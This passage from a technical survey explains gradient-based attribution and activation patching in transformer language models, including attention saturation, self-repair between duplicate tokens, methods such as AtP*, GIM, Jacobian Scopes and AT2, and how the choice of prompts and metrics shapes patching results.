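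In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) looked for false negatives in attribution patching, which estimates how replacing an internal vector would change the loss. The estimate is the change in the vector multiplied by the gradient of the loss. In one test, Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, had to complete "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain". They replaced the model's internal vectors one at a time with those from a matching prompt about Beijing and China, and compared the actual changes in loss with the estimates. Many queries and keys ranked high by actual effect but far lower by estimated effect. In many of these cases, the replacement had changed an attention weight substantially, which suggests saturation.

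Their repair avoids taking a gradient through the softmax. To estimate the effect of a new query, they combine it with the original keys, recompute the scores and apply the softmax to get new weights $a'_k$. Only the part of the model that comes after the weights gets a linear approximation:

$$\delta F \approx \sum_k g_k\,(a'_k - a_k),$$

where $\delta F$ is the change in the output. A new key at position $j$ changes only one score in each row, so the other weights keep their proportions. For each row, the estimate then simplifies to

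$$\delta F \approx \frac{a'_j - a_j}{1-a_j}\,(g_j - \bar g).$$

Redoing the softmax separately for every key would take time that grows with the cube of the prompt length. With this shortcut, the time grows with the square, and the whole repair takes less compute than two forward passes. Kramár and colleagues do part of the calculation with logarithms because computing $1-a_j$ directly becomes unreliable when the weight $a_j$ is very close to one.

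The score gradient and the knockout are both special cases of the formula for keys. If the score changes by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, the weight changes by $a_j(1-a_j)\epsilon$, and the estimate is $R_j\epsilon$. If the new key reduces the weight to zero, the estimate is $-R_j/(1-a_j)$, which is the knockout effect with a minus sign because the output falls. If a replacement key lowers the saturated head's score for "Canada" by 10, the plain gradient predicts that the output will fall by 0.30. Recomputing the softmax gives a fall of 2.96, which is the true value when the readout is linear.

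On the Barcelona prompt, the query-key repair accounted for most of the reduction in false negatives among the attention vectors. This evidence is limited because Kramár and colleagues measured how well their method ranks vectors, not how accurately it estimates the size of effects. They also didn't count false positives, since they recommend checking the top candidates with real interventions. Without those checks, someone reading a gradient map could mistake false positives for real effects.

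Their full method, AtP\*, also addresses a problem after the attention head. A component can raise the answer's logit directly and lower it by almost as much through later layers. The two gradients then nearly cancel, and a small error in one of them can make the estimate many times too small. To reduce this cancellation, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, setting that layer's gradient to zero each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. This helped less on sets of many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. Score gradients can have the same problem because each $g_j$ adds up effects through all the later layers.

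Another remedy for saturation is to average gradients along a path between two inputs, as integrated gradients does. However, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *EAP-GP* that a straight path still runs partly through regions where the gradient is close to zero.

### When similar tokens cover for each other

The repair for keys estimates the effect of changing one key at a time, which can be misleading even when the estimate is correct. In the three-position example, it would correctly give 0.3 and 0.2 for knocking out positions 1 and 2 separately, but it would not show that knocking out both has an effect of 2.7. Replacing the query can reveal more because it changes every score in the row at once and may reduce attention to both positions.

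Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. In their simplest example, a head splits its attention between two positions with identical values, so suppressing either one leaves the output unchanged. They compare this to computer scientist Judea Pearl's firing squad example, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would kill him. Stopping one soldier doesn't save the prisoner, so testing one soldier at a time would suggest that neither caused the death.

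Edin and colleagues prove that self-repair makes score gradients small. They choose a threshold $\varepsilon$ and call a position significant if its attention weight exceeds it. They then assume that all significant positions have the same weight gradient. For every significant position $j$, it follows that

$$|R_j| \le \varepsilon\, a_j \sum_{k\ \text{not significant}} |g_j - g_k| .$$

The proof starts by writing the score gradient as a sum of exchanges, $R_j = a_j\sum_k a_k(g_j - g_k)$. Terms between two significant positions are zero because their weight gradients are equal. In every remaining term, $a_k$ is at most $\varepsilon$, which gives the bound. In the three-position example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound for position 1 is 0.1 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.15, which equals its score gradient.

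Saturation is the case of this proposition with only one significant position. The assumption then holds automatically, and the gradient is small because the other positions have almost no attention to exchange with that one. Knocking out the single significant token shows that the head relies on it, but knocking out one token doesn't show this when two or more significant positions can replace each other.

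The bound is less informative for long prompts, because a thousand positions with weights below 0.01 can together hold most of a head's attention, and the sum on the right can then be large. The gradient is small when positions with different weight gradients hold little attention in total.

### A gradient meant for joint removal

If we already knew which tokens duplicate each other, the group formula would give their joint effect in a linear head directly from the score gradients. Edin and colleagues designed their temperature-adjusted softmax gradient to work without this information. It leaves the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass it divides the scores by a temperature $T$, usually 2, recomputes the attention weights, and uses these flatter weights in the softmax derivative. Positions with little attention then count for more, which strengthens the contrast between them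 and the duplicates.

With $T = 2$, the weights in the three-position example become 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19. Ignoring the constant factor of $1/T$, the score gradients are 0.24, 0.22 and −0.46, compared with 0.15, 0.12 and −0.27 before. The saturated head's gradient for "Canada" rises from 0.03 to 0.25. These gradients are larger in magnitude, but they aren't exact estimates of the joint effect of 2.7, and each row still sums to zero. Edin and colleagues developed the technique by trial and chose the temperature using one model on two datasets. In their tests, very high temperatures often gave worse results.

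They measured how common self-repair is in five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using question answering, fact checking, and sentiment and hate-speech classification. They selected rows of attention that contained at least one of the top 1% of weights, ranked by the product $a\,g$. They counted a row as self-repair if at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and the gradients of those weights were nearly equal, with a standard deviation below a tenth of their mean. Every input contained such rows. The average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200, depending on the model and dataset. This is a small share of all rows, because a model with hundreds of heads produces tens of thousands of rows for even a short text.

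In the selected rows, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. The temperature-adjusted gradient also followed the joint effect more closely than the ordinary gradient did, and Edin and colleagues found the same pattern with three scores. This is good evidence that self-repair occurs in real models, but weaker evidence of how much it matters overall, because they selected rows that met the condition under which the proposition predicts it.

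Their full method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), makes two further changes to the backward pass. The first treats the scale factor in layer normalisation as a constant. Normalisation rescales the residual stream, so removing one component's output tends to amplify the rest, and ordinary gradients include this compensation. The second halves gradients where two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied together, as queries and keys are. If an input of 3 gives a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes all 180, but the gradient times the change in input predicts a drop of 360, because it counts 180 through the query and another 180 through the key.

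GIM did well on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well a method ranks the connections inside a model. The benchmark keeps only the highest-ranked connections and measures how strongly the reduced model favours the right answer. Averaged over 11 combinations of model and task, GIM scored 2.13, the best version of integrated gradients 1.56, and ordinary gradients 0.93. Matching the full model at every size would give a score of 1, so GIM's reduced models often favoured the right answer more strongly than the full models did. On a second measure, the distance from the full model's behaviour, GIM and integrated gradients tied at 0.07, and ordinary gradients scored 0.08. Edin and colleagues object that this measure penalises a method for correctly identifying harmful connections. The objection is reasonable, but an explanation of a model should reproduce its behaviour,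 and GIM has no clear lead in doing so.

Edin and colleagues also scored individual input tokens and tested the rankings by cumulatively replacing tokens with a space. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when the top-ranked tokens are replaced first, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures the change when the lowest-ranked tokens are replaced first, so lower is better. They repeated the test with each of GIM's three changes left out. The averages over five models and six datasets are as follows.

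| Version of GIM | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the temperature adjustment | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without constant normalisation | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The temperature adjustment contributes very little here, even though the test removes tokens jointly, which should favor a method that accounts for self-repair. When Edin and colleagues added it to ordinary gradients without the other two changes, average comprehensiveness fell from 0.38 to 0.37. GIM's results therefore give little support to its treatment of the softmax.

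One likely reason is that the gradient of an input token also includes the value path, where duplicates don't cancel. Two tokens that supply the same useful content both have large products $a\,g$, even when their score gradients are small. A score-gradient map excludes the value path, so self-repair could degrade it more than it degrades the token scores in this test. Edin and colleagues didn't test score-gradient maps separately.

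### What agreement with single knockouts can show

For a head with a linear readout, the formula for the effect of removing a token ties that effect closely to the gradient. The two measures have the same sign, and they are also close in size if no token holds much of the attention. When duplicate tokens share the attention, both measures are small for the same reason. If we validated a gradient map by removing tokens one at a time, a high correlation would therefore confirm that the derivative describes single removals well, but the head might still rely heavily on tokens that score near zero on both measures.

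Zhang and Wang show how much the choice of reference matters. When they judged methods by the effect of patching one head at a time, GIM did worse than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. GIM is designed to estimate joint effects, so there is no particular reason to expect it to match single ones. The single effect is the right reference for deciding whether a particular demonstration can be dropped from a prompt, while the joint effect is the right one for finding out whether the model uses the demonstrations at all.

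Edin and colleagues similarly hold that the joint estimate is appropriate when an intervention would change several interacting scores, and the individual estimate when it would not. They concede that their method assumes the first case. It's hard to tell which scores in later layers a change early in the network will affect, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with depth.

Other parts of a model can also hide reliance. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the outputs of individual heads with outputs from unrelated text in several model families. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. They found this compensation for many heads in later layers. It was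 usually incomplete and varied so much from token to token that removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

Possibly 30% of this compensation came from the final normalisation, which amplified what remained after the removal. Some of the rest came from neurons that normally counteract part of a head's output and did so less once that output was gone. Later components may compensate in these ways whether or not two tokens have similar content, so even a joint knockout within one head can understate how much the model normally uses the tokens.

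### Why repeated demonstrations make this likely

A few-shot prompt repeats the same kind of evidence, so a head that gathers information about the task may attend to every demonstrated answer. Self-repair can occur even if these answers have different value vectors, because the proposition requires only equal weight gradients. "Madrid" and "Rome" can differ in any way that doesn't affect the answer's logit through that head. This is plausible because Gemma's results barely depended on which correct pairs were in the prompt.

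The table below describes a linear head in which every demonstration has a weight gradient of 3 and every other token has a weight gradient of zero. The demonstrations receive a total of 0.9 of the attention in the first three rows, but only 0.2 in the last row because of an attention sink.

| Demonstrations | Weight on each | Score gradient of each | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing all |
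|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.135 | 0.245 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.027 | 0.030 | 2.7 |
| 10, with a large sink | 0.02 | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.6 |

Increasing the number of demonstrations from one to ten makes each score gradient ten times smaller and the effect of removing each demonstration about ninety times smaller, but the head relies just as much on the demonstrations as a group. Most of the drop in the removal effect comes with the second demonstration, because attention can then shift to the other demonstration when one is removed. With ten demonstrations, the effects of removing each one separately add up to 0.30, a ninth of the effect of removing them all together.

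A sink largely prevents this. For the head in the last row, removing one demonstration shifts most of the freed attention to the sink and little to the other nine demonstrations. The effects of removing each demonstration separately then add up to 0.49, compared with 0.6 for removing all ten together. Self-repair within the softmax should therefore be strongest in heads that put most of their attention on the demonstrations.

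Uninformative demonstrations can have the same effect as a sink. In the past-tense task, suppose a head attends equally to all ten verbs, with a weight gradient of 3 for the three informative ones and zero for the rest. Removing one informative verb then lowers the output by 0.23, and removing all three lowers it by 0.9, not much more than three times as much. People usually write prompts in which every demonstration is equally good, and these are harder to test. Testing a gradient map on them requires removing the demonstrations, or the tokens with the same role in each, as a group.

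## From one head's map to one score per context token

GPT2-xl has 1,200 attention heads, and each has a score gradient for every pair of positions where one can attend to the other. A 30-token prompt therefore gives 558,000 gradients, but a list of how much the model relies on each token needs only 30 scores. Those 30 scores depend on how one combines the gradients, and part of a token's influence doesn't appear in any of the gradients.

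### The value path

Score gradients hold the value vectors fixed. For the opposite case, keep every attention weight in a head fixed and change only the value vector at position $j$. Each position $i$ that attends to $j$ receives a share $a_{ij}$ of the change, so

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial v_j} = \sum_{i \ge j} a_{ij}\, u_i .$$

Katz and Wolf derive the same sum when they work out how training updates the value matrix. The sum contains the ordinary attention weights but no score gradients.

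The vector $x_j$ that enters the head at position $j$ also produces a key and a query. Leaving out layer normalisation, the gradient of $F$ with respect to $x_j$ through this head is

$$W_V^{\top} \sum_{i \ge j} a_{ij}\, u_i \;+\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\, W_K^{\top} \sum_{i \ge j} R_{ij}\, q_i \;+\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\, W_Q^{\top} \sum_{m \le j} R_{jm}\, k_m ,$$

where $W_V$, $W_K$ and $W_Q$ are the matrices that turn $x_j$ into a value, a key and a query. The score gradients enter only the key and query terms.

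Suppose the final colon gives half its attention to "Canada" and a quarter to each of two other tokens, and the weight gradients for the logit of "Ottawa" are 2, 3 and 1. The row average is 2, so the score gradient of "Canada" is 0.5 × (2 − 2) = 0. Knocking out "Canada" has no effect either, because the other two tokens also contribute 2 once they share all the attention. Now suppose "Japan" replaces "Canada", with the same key but a weight gradient of −2. The attention weights don't change, but the head's contribution to the logit falls from 2 to 0. The output therefore depends on which country the prompt names, and the whole effect comes from the change in the value vector.

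A large score gradient can also be poor evidence that the model relies on a particular word. Some heads attend by position, for example to the preceding token, whatever it is. In such a head, changing the word hardly changes its score, even when the gradient for that score is large.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how much influence passes through changes in attention weights in six language models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters. Each of the 78 tasks used paired sentences, such as a favourable and an unfavourable version of the same film review. They copied the model's whole internal state at one word and layer from the run on one sentence into the run on the other, and recorded how far the model's preference between two answers moved. They then repeated this with the attention weights of all later layers frozen at their values from the run without the copied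 state. With the weights frozen, 90% of the effect remained, summed over 18,221 combinations of location and layer.

In these tasks, only about a tenth of the total effect ran through changes in attention, and a score-gradient map can describe only that part. Freezing does remove more when more of the effect runs through attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz copied only a single direction of the state, trained to change the answer, freezing removed 0.39 of the effect.

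The figure of 0.90 probably overstates the value path's share for context tokens because the maps also cover the last state before the output, after which there is no attention left to freeze. The paired sentences are also very similar, so their attention patterns may differ little, and none of the tasks was a few-shot prompt. Bakalova and colleagues did find similar evidence for the country–capital task, where keys and queries from other correct prompts worked just as well. Removing a token is different because it always redistributes attention.

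Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, build this distinction into a test of attribution methods. They blank out input tokens at random, with probabilities based on a method's scores, and measure how much the predicted distribution changes. In one version of the test, the attention weights adjust to the damaged input, and in the other they stay fixed. There is no particular reason to expect a map made only of score gradients to do well when the weights are fixed.

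### Positions that hold more than their own token

Above the first layer, the vector at a position also contains information from earlier tokens. Induction heads depend on this. When a token occurs twice, an induction head at the second occurrence attends to the token that followed the first. Olsson and colleagues explain that this requires at least two layers, because in the first layer a key contains information only about its own token. A head in an earlier layer must copy information about each token into the position after it.

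In the country–capital prompt, a head at the final colon could attend to "Madrid" and "Rome" in this way, because both follow a colon. Its score gradients at the earlier colons could be close to zero, even though changing the colon after "Spain" would change the key at "Madrid".

The outputs of function-vector heads at the last position encode the task itself, and adding them to a prompt without useful demonstrations can make a model carry out the task. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they fed the models a sequence of 50 random tokens twice and measured how much each head attended from a repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's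 output over correct prompts for a task, inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much this helped the model predict the correct answer.

Yin and Steinhardt then replaced the outputs of selected heads with average outputs and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy much more than disabling induction heads, except in the smallest model, where the effects were similar. In models above 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads did little more harm than disabling random heads, as long as the top 2% of function-vector heads were left intact. Without this precaution, induction heads had seemed more important, because some heads score high on both measures. Many function-vector heads also act as induction heads early in training. In-context learning can also mean the general fall in prediction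 error over a long text, and induction heads mattered more for that in most of the models.

Function-vector heads tend to lie in slightly deeper layers than induction heads, so the positions they attend to already contain information from other tokens. In Gemma-2 2B, Bakalova and colleagues found that these heads mostly carry information from the demonstrated answers to the final position. The links between demonstrations lie mainly in the lower half of the network. A high score at "Madrid" in a function-vector head may therefore reflect information from "Spain", which the model needs to recognise the pair, or from an earlier demonstration.

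The past-tense task with seven ambiguous verbs shows that this can change the conclusion about which tokens matter. A gradient map that singled out the three clear examples would identify the right positions. But accuracy again fell drastically when Bakalova and colleagues replaced what the final position received from those three with material from a prompt in which all ten examples were clear. The replacements came from good demonstrations of the same task, though they carried no influence from ambiguous verbs.

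Bakalova and colleagues conclude that information about the ambiguity of some examples reaches the clear ones, which can then override the suggestion that the task is simply to copy the verb. The output therefore also depends on the ambiguous verbs, but through the positions of other tokens. When the researchers cut the links between examples, accuracy was 56%, compared with 95% for the full model.

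### Adding up heads and layers

The maps of lower layers contain some of the missing links, such as an entry for "Spain" in the row of "Madrid". A score for each token therefore has to draw on all rows and layers. The simplest rule is to add up all the signed score gradients in a token's column:

$$S_t = \sum_{\text{layers, heads}} \; \sum_{i \ge t} R_{it} .$$

The sum $S_t$ is the rate at which $F$ changes when we add the same small number to every score for position $t$, in every head and layer. Lowering those scores without limit would block all attention to the position, so $S_t$ describes how $F$ changes as we begin a complete knockout. $S_t$ scores a position rather than a token, because in the upper layers a knockout also blocks information the position has gathered from other positions.

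Signed sums can hide disagreement between heads, but taking absolute values creates another problem, as in this invented example with three heads:

| Score gradients in the final row | Sink | "Madrid" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | −0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Head B | −0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Head C | 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Signed sum | −0.64 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

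In the signed sum, "Madrid" scores low because heads A and C partly cancel. The absolute sum ranks the two capitals equally and puts the sink first, although the sink may contribute no content. Norms also discard signs. Katz and Wolf take the norm of each head's whole map, which lets them rank heads but not score individual tokens.

The signed sum is exact for small changes, but it can't show how heads interact when the changes are large. Olsson and colleagues found that in-context learning depends in a complicated way on which combination of heads they disable, and that the heads' separate contributions don't simply add up.

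We can add up the products $a\,g$ in the same way to cover the value path. The total for a position is the rate at which $F$ changes as we scale up all of that position's value vectors by the same factor. The same influence can count more than once, so these totals are not shares of the output. If "Spain" adds 1 to the logit by way of "Madrid", that 1 counts toward "Spain" in the lower layer and again toward "Madrid" in the upper layer.

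Huang and Chan's attribution method, Grad-ELLM, uses such products for the last position only. It sets negative values to zero and sums across layers, which leaves out links such as the one from "Spain" to "Madrid". It also replaces the softmax weights with rescaled query–key products to avoid sharply peaked maps, so its scores no longer estimate the effect of removing a value vector. In tests on Llama and Mistral models, Grad-ELLM was good at finding tokens whose removal changes the output, but no method was consistently best at finding tokens that are enough to preserve it.

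Attention rollout handles mixing by following attention from layer to layer. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) describes the first step, which is to average the attention matrices of all heads in a layer and add the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection. With the scaling in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), and $A^{(\ell)}$ for the average matrix of layer $\ell$, the result for $L$ layers is

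$$\frac{A^{(L)} + I}{2} \cdots \frac{A^{(2)} + I}{2} \cdot \frac{A^{(1)} + I}{2} .$$

Suppose "Madrid" attends to "Spain" with an average weight of 0.6 in one layer, and the final colon attends to "Madrid" with an average weight of 0.5 in the next. With each weight halved, "Spain" receives 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 by this route, even if the final colon never attends to it directly.

Rollout ignores the value vectors and, as *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) points out, gives the same map for every target answer. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) warns that rollout maps may be noisy or diffuse in deep models. Attention sinks may be a more serious problem. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share rollout assigns to it in one layer stays there through the remaining layers. If every later position gave this sink 0.8 of its attention, the sink would hold 99.8%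 of the total after 12 layers.

*Can Vision-Language Models Count?* makes rollout depend on the target by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient before combining the layers. This favours links that have large weights and would raise the target's score if strengthened. But each gradient already includes the response of all later layers, so multiplying the maps of several layers counts that response repeatedly. The final number no longer corresponds to a change in $F$ under any simple intervention.

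### Following the gradient down to the input

Backpropagation combines all these routes correctly for small changes. We can continue it down to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer, where each position still contains only its own token. The resulting gradient includes the value, key and query paths through every layer, but we can't tell from it which heads or positions the influence passed through. Saturation can still make this gradient close to zero, because it passes through the same softmaxes.

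Jacobian Scopes, the method of Liu and colleagues, works this way. Let $x_t$ be the embedding of token $t$ and $h$ the model's final vector at the last position, after normalisation. The Jacobian $J_t = \partial h / \partial x_t$ describes how every component of $h$ responds to every component of $x_t$. Computing the whole matrix would take thousands of backward passes in a large model, but a single pass is enough for one direction $w$ in the space of final vectors. The influence of token $t$ is then

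$$\lVert w^{\top} J_t \rVert_2 ,$$

the largest change along $w$ that a small change to the embedding can cause, per unit of its length. The three variants differ only in the direction.

| Variant | Direction $w$ | What the influence measures |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | The output layer's vector for a chosen token | Sensitivity of that token's logit |
| Fisher Scope | The direction in which a small shift of $h$ changes the prediction most | Sensitivity of the whole predicted distribution |
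| Temperature Scope | The direction of $h$ itself | Sensitivity of the prediction's sharpness |

For Fisher Scope, Liu and colleagues use the top eigenvector of $W^{\top}(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^{\top})W$, where $W$ is the output matrix and $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities. Temperature Scope relies on the fact that lengthening $h$ multiplies every logit by the same factor. If the probabilities of neighbouring numbers form a bell curve, the curve's variance is inversely proportional to the length of $h$.

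All three scores are norms, so they have no sign. They describe the small change with the largest effect, which may not move the embedding towards that of any real word. For an actual swap from $x_t$ to another embedding $x'$, the first-order estimate is $w^{\top} J_t (x' - x_t)$. The influence score only limits how large this estimate can be, so "Madrid" could have a high score even if replacing it with "Lisbon" would barely change the output.

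In their case studies on in-context learning, Liu and colleagues gave LLaMA-3.2 1B series of two-digit numbers separated by commas and applied Temperature Scope to its prediction of the next number. In a chaotic series from the Lorenz system, a model from atmospheric science, stretches that resembled the last few values stood out for their influence on the prediction. The logistic map, a simple formula that also produces chaos, gave a similar result. For Brownian motion, a random walk with no pattern to find, influence was mostly concentrated in the later part of the context, but a sudden drop near the end coincided with high influence at a similar drop much earlier. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the model treating a coincidence as a pattern.

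Liu and colleagues also added a steady drift to the Lorenz series, so that early values no longer resembled recent ones, and their influence fell. This fits their view that the model continues a series by finding its best match in the past. But Temperature Scope measures what affects the model's confidence, and the matching stretches might affect confidence more than they affect the predicted value. Semantic Scope would not easily settle this, because the correct number is only one of about 20 plausible ones. The first few tokens also had raised scores in the Brownian series, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the attention sink.

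For their causal check, they switched to 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a story passage, and 1,000 German–English translations. In six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, they replaced the embeddings of the top 5, 10 and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct word. They combined the drops into one score, which is higher when a method finds tokens with more influence.

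On LAMBADA with LLaMA-3.2 1B, Fisher and Temperature Scope both scored 1.32 and Semantic Scope scored 1.30. A simpler method that multiplies each embedding by its gradient scored 1.28, and random choice scored 0.26. Temperature Scope's lead over the simpler method was larger in Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 1.86 to 1.72.

Liu and colleagues conclude that first-order sensitivity is a reliable proxy for causal relevance. Their results support this for picking out the most influential tokens in ordinary text. They provide little evidence about few-shot prompts, because neither dataset consists of repeated demonstrations that can replace one another, and Liu and colleagues didn't remove the highlighted stretches from the number series.

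### Learning the combination from removals

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) learn how much weight to give each head instead of choosing a rule in advance. Their method, AT2, scores a token by a weighted sum of the attention it receives, with one coefficient per head. To fit the coefficients, they blocked attention to random halves of the context in all heads and layers and recorded how the probability of the model's original response changed. They did this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, which took about 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new text then requires only its attention weights.

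AT2 predicted the effects of removal better than the plain average of all heads, which worked especially badly for Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft. It also consistently outperformed a norm of the gradient at the input embeddings, a close relative of Semantic Scope. Coefficients from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those from the task itself. The attention weights evidently contain useful information that a plain average hides.

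The comparison somewhat favours AT2, because AT2 learned from the same kind of effect that the tests measure. A fixed coefficient per head also can't account for a head that may help with one answer and hurt another. Score gradients depend on the answer, and their signed sum describes the start of the same removal that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used for training. Their comparison did not include this signed sum.

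## Activation patching and its gradient approximation

Activation patching replaces one of a model's internal vectors with the vector that the same component produces on another prompt, and measures how the output changes. Researchers usually judge gradient methods against its results. Bakalova and colleagues made this kind of replacement in Gemma.

To try it on the capitals prompt, we need a second prompt that differs in a controlled way. Suppose we want to find out how information about the task travels from the demonstrations to the answer. We can keep the countries and change what follows them:

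```
Spain: Spanish
Italy: Italian
Canada:
```

A capable model will probably continue with "English". We call the original prompt clean and this one corrupted, and define $F$ as the logit of "Ottawa" minus the logit of "English". The following example of the procedure uses invented numbers.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record $F = 5$.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, record $F = -3$ and save the internal vectors.
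3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace one head's output at the final colon with its saved output from the corrupted run, and let all later layers respond. Suppose that $F$ is now 3.
4. Compare the runs. The patch lowered $F$ by 2, a quarter of the gap of 8 between the two prompts. Repeat this for every component of interest.

The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position plays the same role in both.

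A patch can also target a position instead of a head. Patching the input embedding at "Madrid" is the same as swapping the token, while patching the residual stream there in a higher layer also replaces information the position has gathered from earlier tokens. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives an example from GPT-2 small. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model completes with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag and the answer is "John". In the lower layers, patching the position of the second subject, where the two prompts differ, restores the clean answer. The information moves to the final position around layers 7 and 8, and after that the patch must cover the final position instead. This task is a standard test case known as indirect object identification, and it is called the name task in the rest of this section.

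### Choices that change the result

Patching can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates the parts that represent the language. The capitals prompt allows similar choices.

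| Change to the capitals prompt | What the patches trace |
|---|---|
| "Canada" becomes "Japan" | Which country the prompt asks about |
| "Madrid" and "Rome" become "Spanish" and "Italian" | Whether the task is capitals or languages |
| "Madrid" and "Rome" trade places | Whether the pairs match |
| "Spain: Madrid" becomes "France: Paris" | Which correct pair the prompt contains |

If we change only "Canada", every vector in the demonstrations is identical in both runs, because the causal mask stops earlier positions from receiving information from later ones. Patching "Madrid" therefore has no effect, even though the model needs the demonstrations to do the task.

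The result also depends on the direction of the patch. The steps above describe noising, which puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the clean activation is necessary. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the two using logic gates. If a later component needs both of two inputs (an AND gate), noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one does not restore it. If either input is enough (an OR gate), denoising one restores the behaviour, but noising only one does not break it.

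A few-shot prompt probably contains both inputs that the model needs together and inputs of which any one is enough. A country and its capital resemble the first kind, because Gemma fails on mismatched pairs. Interchangeable demonstrations resemble the second kind, so noising a single demonstration could miss its importance. Denoising it could reveal that importance, provided that one clean demonstration can outweigh the corrupted ones.

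Denoising can also miss parts of a circuit, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by producing "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation already reflects the head's output. Denoising therefore finds only the neuron, while noising finds the neuron, the head and both words.

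The activation can also be replaced without using another prompt. Zero ablation sets it to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the mean because zero has no special meaning inside a model, but they generally recommend contrasting prompts over both. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, treats zero ablation as a fallback for when no contrasting text is available, because zeros put the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use.

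Random noise can cause the same problem. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared swapping a key word for a similar one with adding strong Gaussian noise to its embedding. They tested facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL, restoring five neighbouring feedforward layers at a time. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, as in an influential earlier study, but the peak hardly stood out with word swaps. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the two kinds of corruption picked out different sets of heads whichever output measure they used. One head that detects repeated names seemed to harm performance under noise, although earlier work had found that it helps. Its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared in the noisy runs, which suggests that the noise had broken the mechanism under study.

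The output measure also affects which components look important. Suppose only two answers are possible and a component adds 2 to the logit of the right one. This raises the right answer's probability from 27% to 73%, but from 99% to only 99.9%. Accuracy is even more uneven, because all the credit can go to whichever component tips the answer. On the name task with word swaps, Zhang and Nanda found one of two heads known to work against the right answer when they measured probability, and both when they measured the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust the logit difference most, but warn that it can rise when a patch merely damages the model. The model favours the wrong answer in a corrupted run, so the damage may lower that answer's logit and look like a partial recovery.

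Activation patching is still the natural reference for gradient estimates, because it directly measures the effect that they approximate. Each patching result is the causal effect of one replacement, made in one direction on one pair of prompts and scored with one metric. If a gradient map disagrees with that result, the map may be inaccurate, or it may describe a different change.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, consider the dependence on prompt pairs a flaw and try to avoid it. Their method computes gradients of the loss with respect to the model's parameters on several paraphrases of a prompt, finds the directions these gradients share, and ranks components by how much they contribute to those directions. On twelve tasks in two small models, it performed about as well as or better than attribution patching methods. However, they tested each ranking by replacing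 the top components' activations with those from corrupted prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompts still affected the results.

### One backward pass for all patches

Write $a$ for a component's activation on the clean prompt, $a'$ for its activation on the corrupted prompt and $\delta = a' - a$ for the difference. Treat the output as a function $F(a)$ of this one activation, with the rest of the input fixed and later layers free to respond. The effect of noising is

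$$\Delta = F(a + \delta) - F(a),$$

which is negative when the patch lowers the output. Attribution patching replaces the function with its tangent at $a$:

$$F(a+\delta) \approx F(a) + \nabla_a F \cdot \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a F \cdot \delta .$$

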